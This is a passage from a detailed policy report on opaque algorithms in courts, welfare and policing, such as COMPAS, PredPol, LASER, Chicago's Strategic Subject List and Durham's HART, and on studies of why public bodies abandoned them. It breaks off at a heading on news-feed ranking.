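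Virginia is a useful comparison because the Wisconsin warnings did not apply there. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened after the state introduced risk scores for sentencing. Judges responded to the scores but often departed from the recommendations, and the scores led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the study reports that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. If Wisconsin judges also came to use COMPAS less, that could have happened without the warnings.

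The strongest evidence on how judges respond comes from a randomised trial in Wisconsin, although it tested a different tool at a different stage. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns its scores into a recommendation on bail. *Man and Machine* reports that the trial covered 1,891 cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that giving the judge the PSA had little average effect on decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that it did not significantly improve them. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 70% of the time, but that figure includes cases in which they would have made the same decision without it.

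*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how Pennsylvania's judges also resisted their state's sentencing tool, and reports that such tools have had small effects in other states, which tended to fade. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise find modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, though one pooled analysis of 22 studies, many of them weak, found somewhat less imprisonment. The fear that judges would defer to opaque tools therefore has little support so far. Because judges often set the scores aside, the scores are less dangerous than critics supposed, but also less useful to the courts that pay for them.

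### Arkansas and Idaho: formulas that cut home care

A sentencing judge could give reasons besides a score, but state officials who used a formula to set a disabled person's care often could not, because they adopted the formula's output as their decision.

In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm to set the weekly hours of home care for people with disabilities. Some people with severe disabilities had their care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and nurses could tell them only that the computer had decided. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. The litigation exposed errors that state officials had not noticed, including one in how the software handled cerebral palsy. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the system, and in 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using it.

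The legal ground was narrow. Arkansas had adopted the method without properly notifying the public and inviting comments, as state law requires for new rules. An equally obscure formula would have been allowed if the state had followed that procedure. In 2019 Arkansas switched to a new assessment that sorts people into tiers, and to standard times for each care task. This counts as "use changed", although the new method was also standardised. People could now see how many minutes it allowed for each task, such as a bath.

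Idaho used a budget tool to set how much it would spend on each adult with a developmental disability. When budgets fell, the state refused to reveal the calculation, calling it a trade secret. A court order opened the tool to inspection, which showed that the state had discarded most of the records meant for building the formula because they were incomplete or plainly wrong. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge examined whether the formula was sound, which the Wisconsin court had declined to do for COMPAS. The judge held that the tool violated constitutional due process because its results were arbitrary, and that the notices did so too because they didn't give people enough information to challenge a cut. Use changed here too, as Idaho agreed in a 2017 settlement to develop a new method.

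### SyRI and Bridges: privacy law in Europe

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data such as tax, benefits and housing records to pick out people to investigate for fraud. Public bodies had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters could then adapt. It said the model was a simple decision tree, but the District Court of The Hague could not check this.

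In February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law was too opaque and had too few safeguards to justify the intrusion. It objected that nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked and that people were not told it had flagged them, though it did not require the state to publish the full model. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a separate law that lets public bodies pool and analyse data in partnerships against crime. Critics called it "Super SyRI", so it is debatable whether the change lasted.

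In Britain, South Wales Police scanned people's faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the practice in court. He lost in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The court found that the rules breached Article 8 because they left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. It found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient for that reason.

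The third finding comes closest to the technical warnings. British public bodies have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality, and the police had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not reveal what faces it had used for training, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from their duty. This is a stronger answer to trade secrecy than Wisconsin's written warning, because a force that cannot get the information must test the software another way. The ruling did not ban facial recognition. South Wales Police paused its use and later resumed it under a new policy with more rules.

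### What companies must explain in the EU

EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dividing the work between credit agencies and lenders left a gap in these rules. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculated scores and sold them to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions, but the banks did not know how it had calculated the scores. A woman who had been refused a loan therefore could not get a proper explanation from either.

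The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency must then meet the legal conditions for such decisions and is responsible for the explanation. By this reasoning, a company cannot avoid the rules by having a human make the final decision if that human nearly always follows the score.

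In February 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Dun & Bradstreet could, for example, tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This standard is demanding for explanations produced after the fact, because they must describe the actual calculation and not just a plausible one.

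Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret, and Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access in such cases. A company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access, case by case. Loomis had no equivalent process, and neither his side nor the judges examined how COMPAS worked, even in confidence. The EU judgments reached "rule made", and their effect on practice depends on people asking for explanations and authorities checking that the answers are true.

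### Old law and new evidence

The judges mostly applied law that was not about AI. Loomis's lawyers relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case about a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen in full. The European Convention dates from 1950, and in 1995 EU law gave people a right to know the logic of automated decisions. Idaho's plaintiffs sued in 2012, before the best-known warnings appeared, so those warnings cannot have prompted the case.

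Technical criticism mattered more as evidence. In the Bridges case, an expert on facial recognition explained to the court how unbalanced training data can cause bias. Lawyers argued *Loomis* in April 2016, and ProPublica published its study in May. When the court wrote its warning about minority offenders in July, it cited that study and older research that raised the same concern, but said it was not endorsing any of the studies. ProPublica probably helped shape this warning, one of five, but the court still let judges keep using COMPAS.

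## 2018 to 2021: police forces drop prediction software

Police in Los Angeles, Chicago, Santa Cruz and the English county of Durham stopped using prediction tools between 2017 and 2020, though no court had ordered them to. The record is fullest for Los Angeles, because the civilian commission that oversees its police had an inspector general review the tools while they were still in use. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used both LASER, which produced lists of people to watch and maps of areas to patrol, and PredPol, which forecast where crimes would happen.

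### LASER: twelve names per district

LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) started with federal money in 2009 and had reached 16 of the LAPD's 21 districts by 2018. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with repeat offenders as the tumours. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), analysts in each district were meant to read arrest reports, investigation reports and the cards officers fill in when they stop someone, looking for violence or guns. They were to score each person they picked, and the 12 people with the highest scores would become the district's "chronic offenders".

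Officers then received a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and vehicle. They could send the person a letter, knock on the door or check that the person was following the terms of parole. The standard bulletin included a warning that the person was not currently wanted for any crime and that being on the list did not justify a stop or an arrest.

In 2017 the LAPD changed the formula to give repeated arrests more weight. In a hypothetical example, police records describe a man named Marcus as a gang member on probation. In the past two years, officers have arrested him twice for violent crimes and once for carrying a handgun, and have filled in four cards on him that count as "quality police contacts".

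| Marcus's record | Points under the original rules | Points under the 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On probation | 5 | 5 |
| Two arrests for violent crimes | 5 | 10 |
| One arrest with a handgun | 5 | 5 |
| Four quality police contacts | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 29 |

LASER's opacity came from secrecy and poor documentation, not machine learning, since anyone can do this sum by hand. Four of the eight districts that the inspector general's staff visited never wrote to the people on their lists. The written rules did not define a violent crime, specify whether carrying a gun counted as using one, or cover arrests that prosecutors had dropped. If prosecutors had dropped one of Marcus's violent cases, the 2017 rules would have allowed a cautious analyst to leave out that arrest and the handgun arrest and give him 19 points, or a less cautious one to count both and give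 him 29.

Contacts with police also added points, and the bulletins encouraged officers to seek out the people listed. Being listed could therefore help keep someone on the list, much as past patrols lead to new ones in the feedback-loop model. However, staff told the inspector general that only contacts involving a gun added points.

The points often did not decide who went on the list. Five of the eight districts took informal suggestions from officers, and two ignored the points system. Three districts included people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Of the 637 people in the LAPD's database, 112 had no points. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest involving a gun. Publishing the formula would have revealed little about how police chose people.

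The inspector general had trouble finding out how the list affected the people on it. The database recorded no follow-up for almost 30% of them. Officers who tried to check on someone failed to find the person about 70% of the time. A third of all entries were arrests, but the records usually did not show whether LASER had led to them. Only one complaint and one use of force appeared to be connected to the list. This is weak evidence that the list did little harm, because people who did not know they were on it were unlikely to complain about it.

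LASER also sent officers to 40 zones with a history of gun crime. Three of the zones contained police buildings, so the tracking system counted cars parked there as patrols. Those parked cars may have accounted for a third of all recorded hours. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and by 4% in the rest of the same districts. In six of 13 districts, the zones did no better than the areas around them. The inspector general could not determine from these records whether LASER reduced crime.

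### PredPol's record in Los Angeles and Plainfield

PredPol used ten years of crime records to pick out boxes on a map, each about 500 by 500 feet, where it rated the risk of crime highest for the next 12 hours. The LAPD used it to predict vehicle theft and theft from vehicles, and officers were supposed to visit the boxes when they had no calls to answer.

In January 2019, LAPD vehicles made 24,247 visits to 1,359 PredPol boxes. About 74% of these visits lasted less than a minute, so many officers were probably just driving through. The two boxes where police spent the most time both contained police buildings. The LAPD's two tracking systems also produced very different figures. For 2018, one recorded 9 hours of PredPol patrols in the Harbor district and the other recorded 373. The inspector general therefore could not establish whether PredPol reduced crime.

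The best evidence for PredPol came from people with a stake in it. Mohler, who co-founded the company, and his colleagues (2015) tested its algorithm in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. They reported that it predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a police analyst did. Patrols that followed its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analyst's had no significant effect. The trial showed that the method could work, but the LAPD's records were too poor to show whether it worked in everyday use.

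Outsiders checked the software's predictions only after most of the well-known cancellations. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes later reported there between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 of the forecasts, or less than 0.5%, matched the type, place and shift of a reported crime.

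PredPol issued about 80 forecasts a day for Plainfield, but the city recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period. Even if each crime had matched exactly one forecast, the hit rate would have been only 1.4%. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that the software anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, and describes the forecasts as slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The actual hit rate, below 0.5%, still matters to a police chief because officers would have had to cover more than 200 boxes for each one that matched a crime.

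Plainfield was the only one of 38 places that gave The Markup enough patrol data for this test, so other cities may have had better or worse results. Plainfield police said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols, so PredPol could not argue that officers had prevented the predicted crimes by turning up. The city had paid $20,500 for the first year, and a police captain said it dropped the software because officers hardly used it, if at all.

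The Markup's earlier investigation, in 2021, found that PredPol's forecasts fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods across the 38 places, as critics had feared. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day, so there was no clear sign that the forecasts led to more arrests.

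### Why Los Angeles stopped

The campaign against both tools began well before the audit. In May 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local activist group, published a critical report and asked for an official review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The police commission held a hearing in July. In August the commission ordered the review, and the LAPD suspended its list of chronic offenders without telling the public.

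The inspector general reported in March 2019. On 5 April, Chief Michel Moore told the commissioners in a memo that officers would stop using the bulletins and go back to tracking parolees and people recently released from jail, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. The LAPD also ended the LASER zones that month.

Both the timing and the recorded reasons suggest that criticism ended LASER. The inspector general wrote that the LAPD had begun to revise the list in response to concerns from his office and the community. Lack of money is a weaker explanation. By September 2018 LASER had spent almost all of its roughly $900,000 in federal grants, but the LAPD still planned to extend it to the last five districts in 2019. Poor results also mattered, but the evidence of them came from a review that the campaigners had requested. It is harder to test the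 effect of criticism by comparison, because no other force is known to have run the same programme without local critics.

The campaign therefore probably caused the end of LASER by prompting the audit. But the campaigners objected mainly to racial profiling and surveillance, and the inspector general mostly criticised inconsistent selection and bad records. Neither complaint had much to do with the fear of models too complex to understand.

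PredPol lasted a year longer. Moore told the commission in April 2019 that dropping it would put officers at a disadvantage. In October the coalition presented a letter against it from more than 400 academics, but the commissioners voted 3–0 to keep it with more oversight and regular public reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data to predict where crimes will occur*. Moore ended its use immediately in a memo dated 15 April 2020. He cited the city's financial crisis and the pandemic, which had led to a freeze on new contracts. Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that community organising was the real cause.

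The October vote counts against Khan's account, because the commissioners had heard the criticism and kept the software anyway. Moore's explanation is hard to reconcile with the audit's finding that the LAPD was getting PredPol free of charge in March 2019. Ending it would have saved a licence fee only if the company had since started charging or was about to. There were some indirect costs, such as the dashboard that tracked patrols, but the audit gives no separate figure for them.

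According to Good Times' *Was It Racist?*, Palo Alto and Mountain View, also in California, had already dropped PredPol before the pandemic because their leaders saw no results. Doubts about whether the software worked could evidently end a contract without a budget crisis. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, told KQED in *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* that after ten years and enough public pressure, it was an easy decision for the LAPD. Most likely, the pandemic determined when the LAPD dropped PredPol, and the criticism and lack of proven results made the software easy to give up.

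LASER and PredPol both count as "use changed" in Los Angeles, but the LAPD was not giving up data-based policing. It had announced a new approach called "precision policing" before LASER ended.

### Chicago: a list that outlived its evaluation

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built it for the police, who received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. For each person, the version that police tried out in 2013 simply counted the murder victims whom police had arrested with that person, and those whom they had arrested with one of that person's fellow arrestees.

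Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated that version for RAND, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They followed the 426 people on the list for a year and compared them with similar people who were not on it. Three of Chicago's 405 murder victims that year were on the list. Being on it made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot, but it made an arrest for a shooting 2.9 times as likely, a result based on only nine arrests. Police told the researchers that they had used the list to look for suspects after shootings.

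The prediction had some value. People on the list were over 200 times as likely to be murdered as residents with no criminal record, although more than 99% of them survived the year. The police had no clear plan for helping them. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations by commanders at police management meetings, and two thirds of them did not mention the list. Most districts told officers only to contact the people on it.

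When RAND published these results, the police replied that they were already using version 5. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) points out that neither RAND nor the police had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The model covered everyone arrested in a four-year period, so 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. They included people with one minor arrest but not gunshot victims whom police had never arrested. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, when a replacement model came into use.

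Version 5 used only eight facts about a person, such as age at the latest arrest and number of times shot, but police still misunderstood it. One commander estimated that about 95% of those with a score were gang members or associates, when the department had identified 16.3% as gang members in its data. An outside analysis, reposted by the AI Incident Database, found that gang membership had little effect on the predictions and that having been shot or assaulted mattered far more. As in Los Angeles, secrecy and bad record-keeping were bigger obstacles than mathematical complexity.

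The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they would end the programme, and did so on 1 November, a month after the federal grant period ended. The timing suggests that money was the reason. RAND's unfavourable evaluation had appeared three years earlier, but the police continued the programme and later launched a new model. The inspector general's advisory could not have been the cause because it came out after the programme had ended, although the review behind it was under way by April 2019.

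The advisory gives no official reason for the decision, but it contains strong circumstantial evidence that the end of the grant was the cause. In January 2019 the police had no plan for running the model once the grant ended. In August they still did not have a copy of the algorithm, which they would have needed to continue without the university. The LAPD, by contrast, planned to expand LASER even after spending its grants, and stopped only when its critics had won a review. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, stressed the years of public criticism and the study that found the list ineffective. Those may help to explain why the police did not look for new funding, but the end of the grant better explains why the list ended.

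Chicago also counts as "use changed", but no rule stopped the police from bringing the list back. They told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that they might build similar programmes in the future.

### Durham: a model too complex to explain

HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, was much closer to what technical critics had warned about. From 2016 it helped custody officers in Durham sort arrested people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. People at moderate risk could enter a rehabilitation scheme and avoid prosecution. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), written by legal scholars and people who worked on HART, reports that the tool used 34 facts about each person and contained more than 4.2 million decision points. The force could have published all of these, but a reader would have needed a very long time to understand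 them.

This complexity added little accuracy. HART was right in 62.8% of about 15,000 cases that were not used to build it. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that in a later comparison covering arrests in 2016 and 2017, HART was right 53.8% of the time, only slightly more often than custody officers, who were right 52.2% of the time. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* likens the result to flipping a coin, which is too harsh because HART chose among three categories and random guessing would be right only a third of the time.

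Criticism did lead Durham police to drop one of HART's inputs. The model had used Mosaic, the data company Experian's system for sorting households into types with labels such as "Asian Heritage". Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, called such categories offensive and crude, and Durham later told the Law Gazette that it no longer used the data. Experian denied that the categories were crude.

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, by Thompson's account, though Fair Trials dates the end to 2021. The force said that continuing to refine the model to the required ethical and legal standards, some of which it had helped to develop, would take too many resources. Oswald and colleagues proposed a framework under which police would periodically revalidate a model, look for bias and have an expert who can explain it. By the force's own account, oversight created the demand for resources, so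 limited resources and criticism overlap as explanations for Durham's decision. The research project had also finished, which gave the force a natural point to stop.

### Santa Cruz and the city bans

In 2011 Santa Cruz, where PredPol had its headquarters, became one of the first cities to use the company's software. In June 2020 it became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Its police had already stopped using the software by then, though accounts differ about when. KQED reports that they stopped in 2017, when Andy Mills became police chief, but Mills told Good Times in 2018 that he had made PredPol part of his neighbourhood policing. A sergeant recalled that many officers had given up on it before Mills arrived because they did not think it worked.

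The ban therefore made it harder for Santa Cruz to return to PredPol, rather than ending its use. To allow predictive policing again, the council would have to find that the technology rests on peer-reviewed research and protects civil rights, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2020), which campaigns for limits on federal power. Mayor Justin Cummings argued that biased policing produces biased data. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the company never used arrest data. But uneven reporting by residents can also distort the forecasts.

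The protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020 probably made the vote easier, but they didn't prompt the proposal, which Cummings and two colleagues had put forward in January.

The same ordinance banned facial recognition, which Santa Cruz did not use. San Francisco had passed the first such city ban in 2019. Oakland Privacy's *First Municipal Ban on Predictive Policing in Santa Cruz* counts Santa Cruz as the eighth city to ban facial recognition, after San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and four cities in Massachusetts. According to the digital rights group EFF, Oakland and New Orleans had also banned predictive policing by early 2021, and New Orleans had prohibited some forms of biometric surveillance.

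Some limits on facial recognition did not last. In July 2022, after a rise in murders, the New Orleans council allowed police to use it when investigating violent crimes. From July 2021, Virginia required local police to get the state legislature's approval to use the technology, but a year later it let them use it under set conditions. Both places had reached "rule made" but loosened their rules in less than two years.

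## Why public bodies cancelled algorithms: two studies of many cases

Los Angeles, Chicago and Durham gave up prediction tools for different mixes of reasons. Two studies looked for patterns across many such decisions. In 2022 the Data Justice Lab, a research group, published a study of 61 automated systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned. In 2024 a team based mostly at Carnegie Mellon University examined 40 algorithms that critics wanted to stop, 24 of which had been abandoned in at least one place. Both studies found that outside criticism often came before a system ended, but neither could establish how often it was the cause.

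### Sixty-one systems, one of them in health

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found the cases for *Automating Public Services* by asking researchers and campaigners for examples and by searching news reports, government documents and websites. They covered Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and stopped collecting in September 2020. For 12 of the cases, they also studied documents in more depth and interviewed 23 people in total.

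Public bodies dropped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums coded as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition. These 18, nearly a third of the "cancelled systems", may never have been in use, although some police forces in those places may already have tried the technology through free trials.

Policing and law account for 32 of the 61 cases, and 17 of those 32 involve facial recognition. Another 12 concern welfare and benefit fraud, 5 concern child protection and 4 concern education. The only health case is HealthSMART, a records and management system for hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria. Its cost rose from A$240 million to A$566 million because American software had to be largely rewritten for local use, and the state gave up on it in 2012. The study therefore includes no hospital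 that stopped using an opaque risk model, but it looked only at government systems, so it would have missed a private hospital that did.

The 61 cases are a useful but incomplete list of abandoned black-box systems. The study defines an automated system broadly enough to include Canada's Phoenix payroll software, which paid about 150,000 civil servants late or wrongly. Yet it leaves out Chicago's Strategic Subject List and the Arkansas home care formula, both of which had ended before September 2020.

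### The recorded reasons

Redden and colleagues noted every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision. These were the six most common:

| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 | 51% |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 | 43% |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
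| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 | 20% |

These shares add up to more than 100% because one system can have several factors. Including the four less common categories, such as political intervention and problems with procurement, the researchers recorded 147 factors, or about 2.4 per system. The table shows how often each factor was present, but not how much it mattered or how often factors overlapped. For example, anywhere from 26 to 50 of the systems could have faced criticism from civil society, journalists or both.

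Of the 19 cases classed as "legal action", nine are city councils passing bans and ten are legal challenges. Legal challenges therefore played a part in about 16% of cases, about half the table's figure for "legal action".

Doubts about effectiveness sometimes had little to do with outside critics. Kent Police in England dropped PredPol in 2018, although the software had done well in the company's own trial there. The force said PredPol was good at predicting where crime was likely, but that it was harder to show that it had reduced crime. The force also wanted to stop paying a licence fee. Police in the Swiss canton of Solothurn watched two other forces use a burglary forecasting system and decided that it offered no clear benefit for its price.

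In other cases, an oversight body acted on the doubts. A British project claimed that its tool for predicting gun and knife crime was up to 75% accurate, but tests by West Midlands Police found it was 14% to 19% accurate in their area. The force's ethics committee, a voluntary group of outside experts, refused in August 2020 to let development continue. As with LASER, poor results and outside scrutiny both contributed to the decision. Almost every case with a critical government review also had critical press coverage, which may have either prompted the review or reported it.

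Press coverage probably caused New Jersey's moratorium on Clearview AI, a company that matches photographs against billions of images taken from the web. In January 2020 the state's attorney general told police to stop using its service, days after the New York Times described how it worked. He said he had not heard of the company until that week. The timing and his stated reason both suggest that the article prompted his decision. A budget problem or a disappointing trial is an unlikely explanation, because he had not known about the product.

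### How often opacity was the complaint

Opacity is not one of the ten categories, so the totals cannot show how often it led to a cancellation. Only about half a dozen case summaries mention that people could not see how a system reached its results, and in those cases it was rarely the only problem.

The clearest example is a child protection model that Los Angeles County tested on past cases in 2014. A county report later criticised it for being a "closed 'black box' model" and for its false positive rate of 95%, which would have overwhelmed staff. The county went on to explore building its own model. Massachusetts gave six reasons for rejecting bail risk scores in 2019, including that defendants would struggle to challenge a proprietary tool. In Bristol, England, the supplier of a tool that rated benefit claims by risk kept the criteria confidential, but the council said it dropped the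 tool because it had not saved staff enough work.

Secrecy mattered more in Houston, where teachers sued over software that rated their performance. The vendor treated the formula as a trade secret, so teachers facing dismissal could not check their scores. A court ruled for the teachers on due process grounds, and the school district ended its contract in 2016 without buying a replacement.

Some of the cases are too old for the early warnings to have influenced them, so governments could evidently drop bad software without being warned that it was opaque. Indiana cancelled its automated welfare system in 2009, and three others, including HealthSMART, had ended or stalled by 2012.

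The case of facial recognition is better evidence that research could influence policy. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial facial analysis software and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for white men. Many organisations cited it when they later stopped selling or using facial recognition. The persuasive complaint was about unequal errors rather than opacity.

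### How campaigns unfolded

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, reconstructed 40 campaigns from news stories, court documents, public records and social media posts. Their cases include company products as well as government systems, and 16 campaigns took place outside the United States. None concerned the ranking of news. They divided the path to abandonment into six phases:

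1. Discovery: people learn that an algorithm exists, or that it may cause harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics test its outputs or investigate how its owner designed and adopted it.
3. Dissemination: they publicise their findings through the press, protests or social media.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds, whether by denying the problem, accepting it or arguing in court.
5. Decision: the owner keeps, repairs or abandons the algorithm, or a court or legislature ends its use.
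6. Death: the owner shuts it down and may reverse past decisions or compensate people, though most do neither.

Campaigns can repeat or skip phases. Pittsburgh began testing software that forecast crime hot spots in February 2017 without telling residents. The public could first learn of it in October 2018, when the researchers involved published a paper. Students then requested records, which showed that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing. In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, the students started a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. The city announced that the pilot had ended, and in September the council banned predictive policing.

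Redden and colleagues cite a local newspaper's report that the mayor had paused the programme in December 2019, six months before the petition. The petition may therefore have been less decisive than the timeline of public events suggests, because such timelines can easily give the credit to the most visible event. Earlier criticism may still have influenced the mayor, since members of a task force on public algorithms had raised concerns about racial bias.

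Johnson and colleagues also compared campaigns that succeeded quickly with those that dragged on or failed, and identified seven factors:

| Factor | Helped abandonment | Hindered it |
|---|---|---|
| Who encounters the algorithm | Customers use it directly | An agency uses it on people who may not know |
| Stated purpose | Critics can see and contest it | The owner leaves it unclear |
| Dependence | It stands alone, like a chatbot | Other processes rely on it |
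| Public notice | The owner announces it before use | It comes to light months or years later |
| Access | Outsiders can test it | Only staff can run it |
| Visibility | Complaints spread or reach the press | The owner settles them privately |
| Law | Lawmakers ban that type of system | Critics must sue under existing laws |

The speed of cancellation could vary widely. The US National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after a user posted its harmful dieting advice in May 2023. Court challenges took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked about 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over the state's care budgets.

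Public notice and access both concern secrecy, which suggests that opacity protected systems by delaying criticism that might have ended them. Missouri, by contrast, published its planned formula for home care before using it, so legal aid groups and researchers could work with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. Outside researchers found that the formula contained logical errors and would severely cut care for a large group.

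These seven factors are plausible, but they come from a close reading of selected cases. The paper calls some outcomes "significantly" more likely without reporting a statistical test, and a factor such as visibility may partly reflect how serious the harm was. A chatbot also costs less to replace than a state's system for allocating care, regardless of who objects to it.

### Why the counts cannot settle the cause

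Johnson and colleagues counted 24 of 40 systems as abandoned, but this is not a 60% success rate for campaigns because of how they chose and classified the cases. They picked well-documented cases from a range of fields, and stopped adding more when new ones revealed no new themes. They defined abandonment as a response to actual or possible harm, which excludes systems dropped purely over cost. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it. PredPol is included because Los Angeles dropped it, although dozens of other US cities had contracts with the company.

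The Data Justice Lab's study has the opposite gap, since it includes only systems that governments stopped or banned. Suppose that 1,000 public bodies used automated systems and 61 dropped them, 26 of which had faced civil society criticism, as in the study. What this implies depends on how many of the 1,000 had been criticised:

| Bodies criticised | Dropped after criticism | Dropped without criticism | Apparent effect |
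|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 26 of 200 (13%) | 35 of 800 (4%) | Criticism triples the rate |
| 430 | 26 of 430 (6%) | 35 of 570 (6%) | None |
| 700 | 26 of 700 (4%) | 35 of 300 (12%) | Criticised systems survive more often |

In every row, 43% of the cancelled systems had faced criticism. No one can tell which row is closest to reality without knowing how many systems stayed in use and how many of those had faced criticism.

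Newer work shows how much the choice of cases affects the reasons researchers find. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 91 involved an organisation abandoning an AI system between 2016 and 2025, and ethical concerns contributed in 81 of them. They also surveyed people who build or manage AI, who described 17 systems that their organisations had abandoned or that the respondents thought should have been abandoned. Ethical concerns were a factor in only 3 of these, while technical and practical problems in development were a factor in 14. The survey had only 28 eligible respondents, so its percentages are unreliable. But the contrast is expected, because a database of controversies collects systems that someone has publicly accused of causing harm.

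Such databases rarely include quiet cancellations. *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'* (Booth, 2025), a Guardian article based on freedom of information requests, reported that British ministers had shut down or dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system. Officials had admitted internally that it was hard to make such systems reliable and test them thoroughly. If most failed pilots end quietly, public counts overstate how much critics contribute to cancellations.

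The recorded reasons may be wrong too. Johnson and colleagues found that few owners explained publicly why they had abandoned an algorithm. They suspected that some had unstated financial motives. Durham police stopped using Experian's household categories in 2018, the year Big Brother Watch criticised them, but a leader of the HART project said the reason was cost, not ethics. This makes it less certain that criticism led to the change.

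### A comparison that would be more informative

A better study would start with every public body that used one type of tool in, say, 2016, and follow them for ten years. For each one, researchers would record when local criticism began, how well the tool performed, what it cost and when the contract came up for renewal. They could then compare how often criticised and uncriticised bodies dropped similar tools in the same year.

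The criticised tools might still have been worse to begin with, but researchers could use contract dates to test whether criticism itself led to cancellations. Suppose a national newspaper exposes a product that hundreds of agencies use. Agencies whose contracts expired in the three months before the article should resemble those whose contracts expired in the three months after, because the dates were set years earlier. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second declined to renew, the article would be the most likely explanation, provided that budgets and laws had not changed. Researchers would need a full list of users and contract dates, but most of the governments in the Data Justice Lab's study did not even publish a list of the systems they used.

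## From 2018: news feeds, from voluntary explanations to audits required by law

Neither study of abandoned algorithms included a case of news ranking. A police force can drop its forecasting tool and carry on policing, but a social media company earns its money from the feed and has little reason to give up the software that keeps people looking at it. Critics of news ranking had mostly asked for disclosure, and until 2023 the companies largely decided what to disclose. Since August 2023, EU law has required the largest platforms to explain their ranking, to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling (using data about a person to predict their interests), and to pay for a yearly audit.

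### How a feed ranks posts

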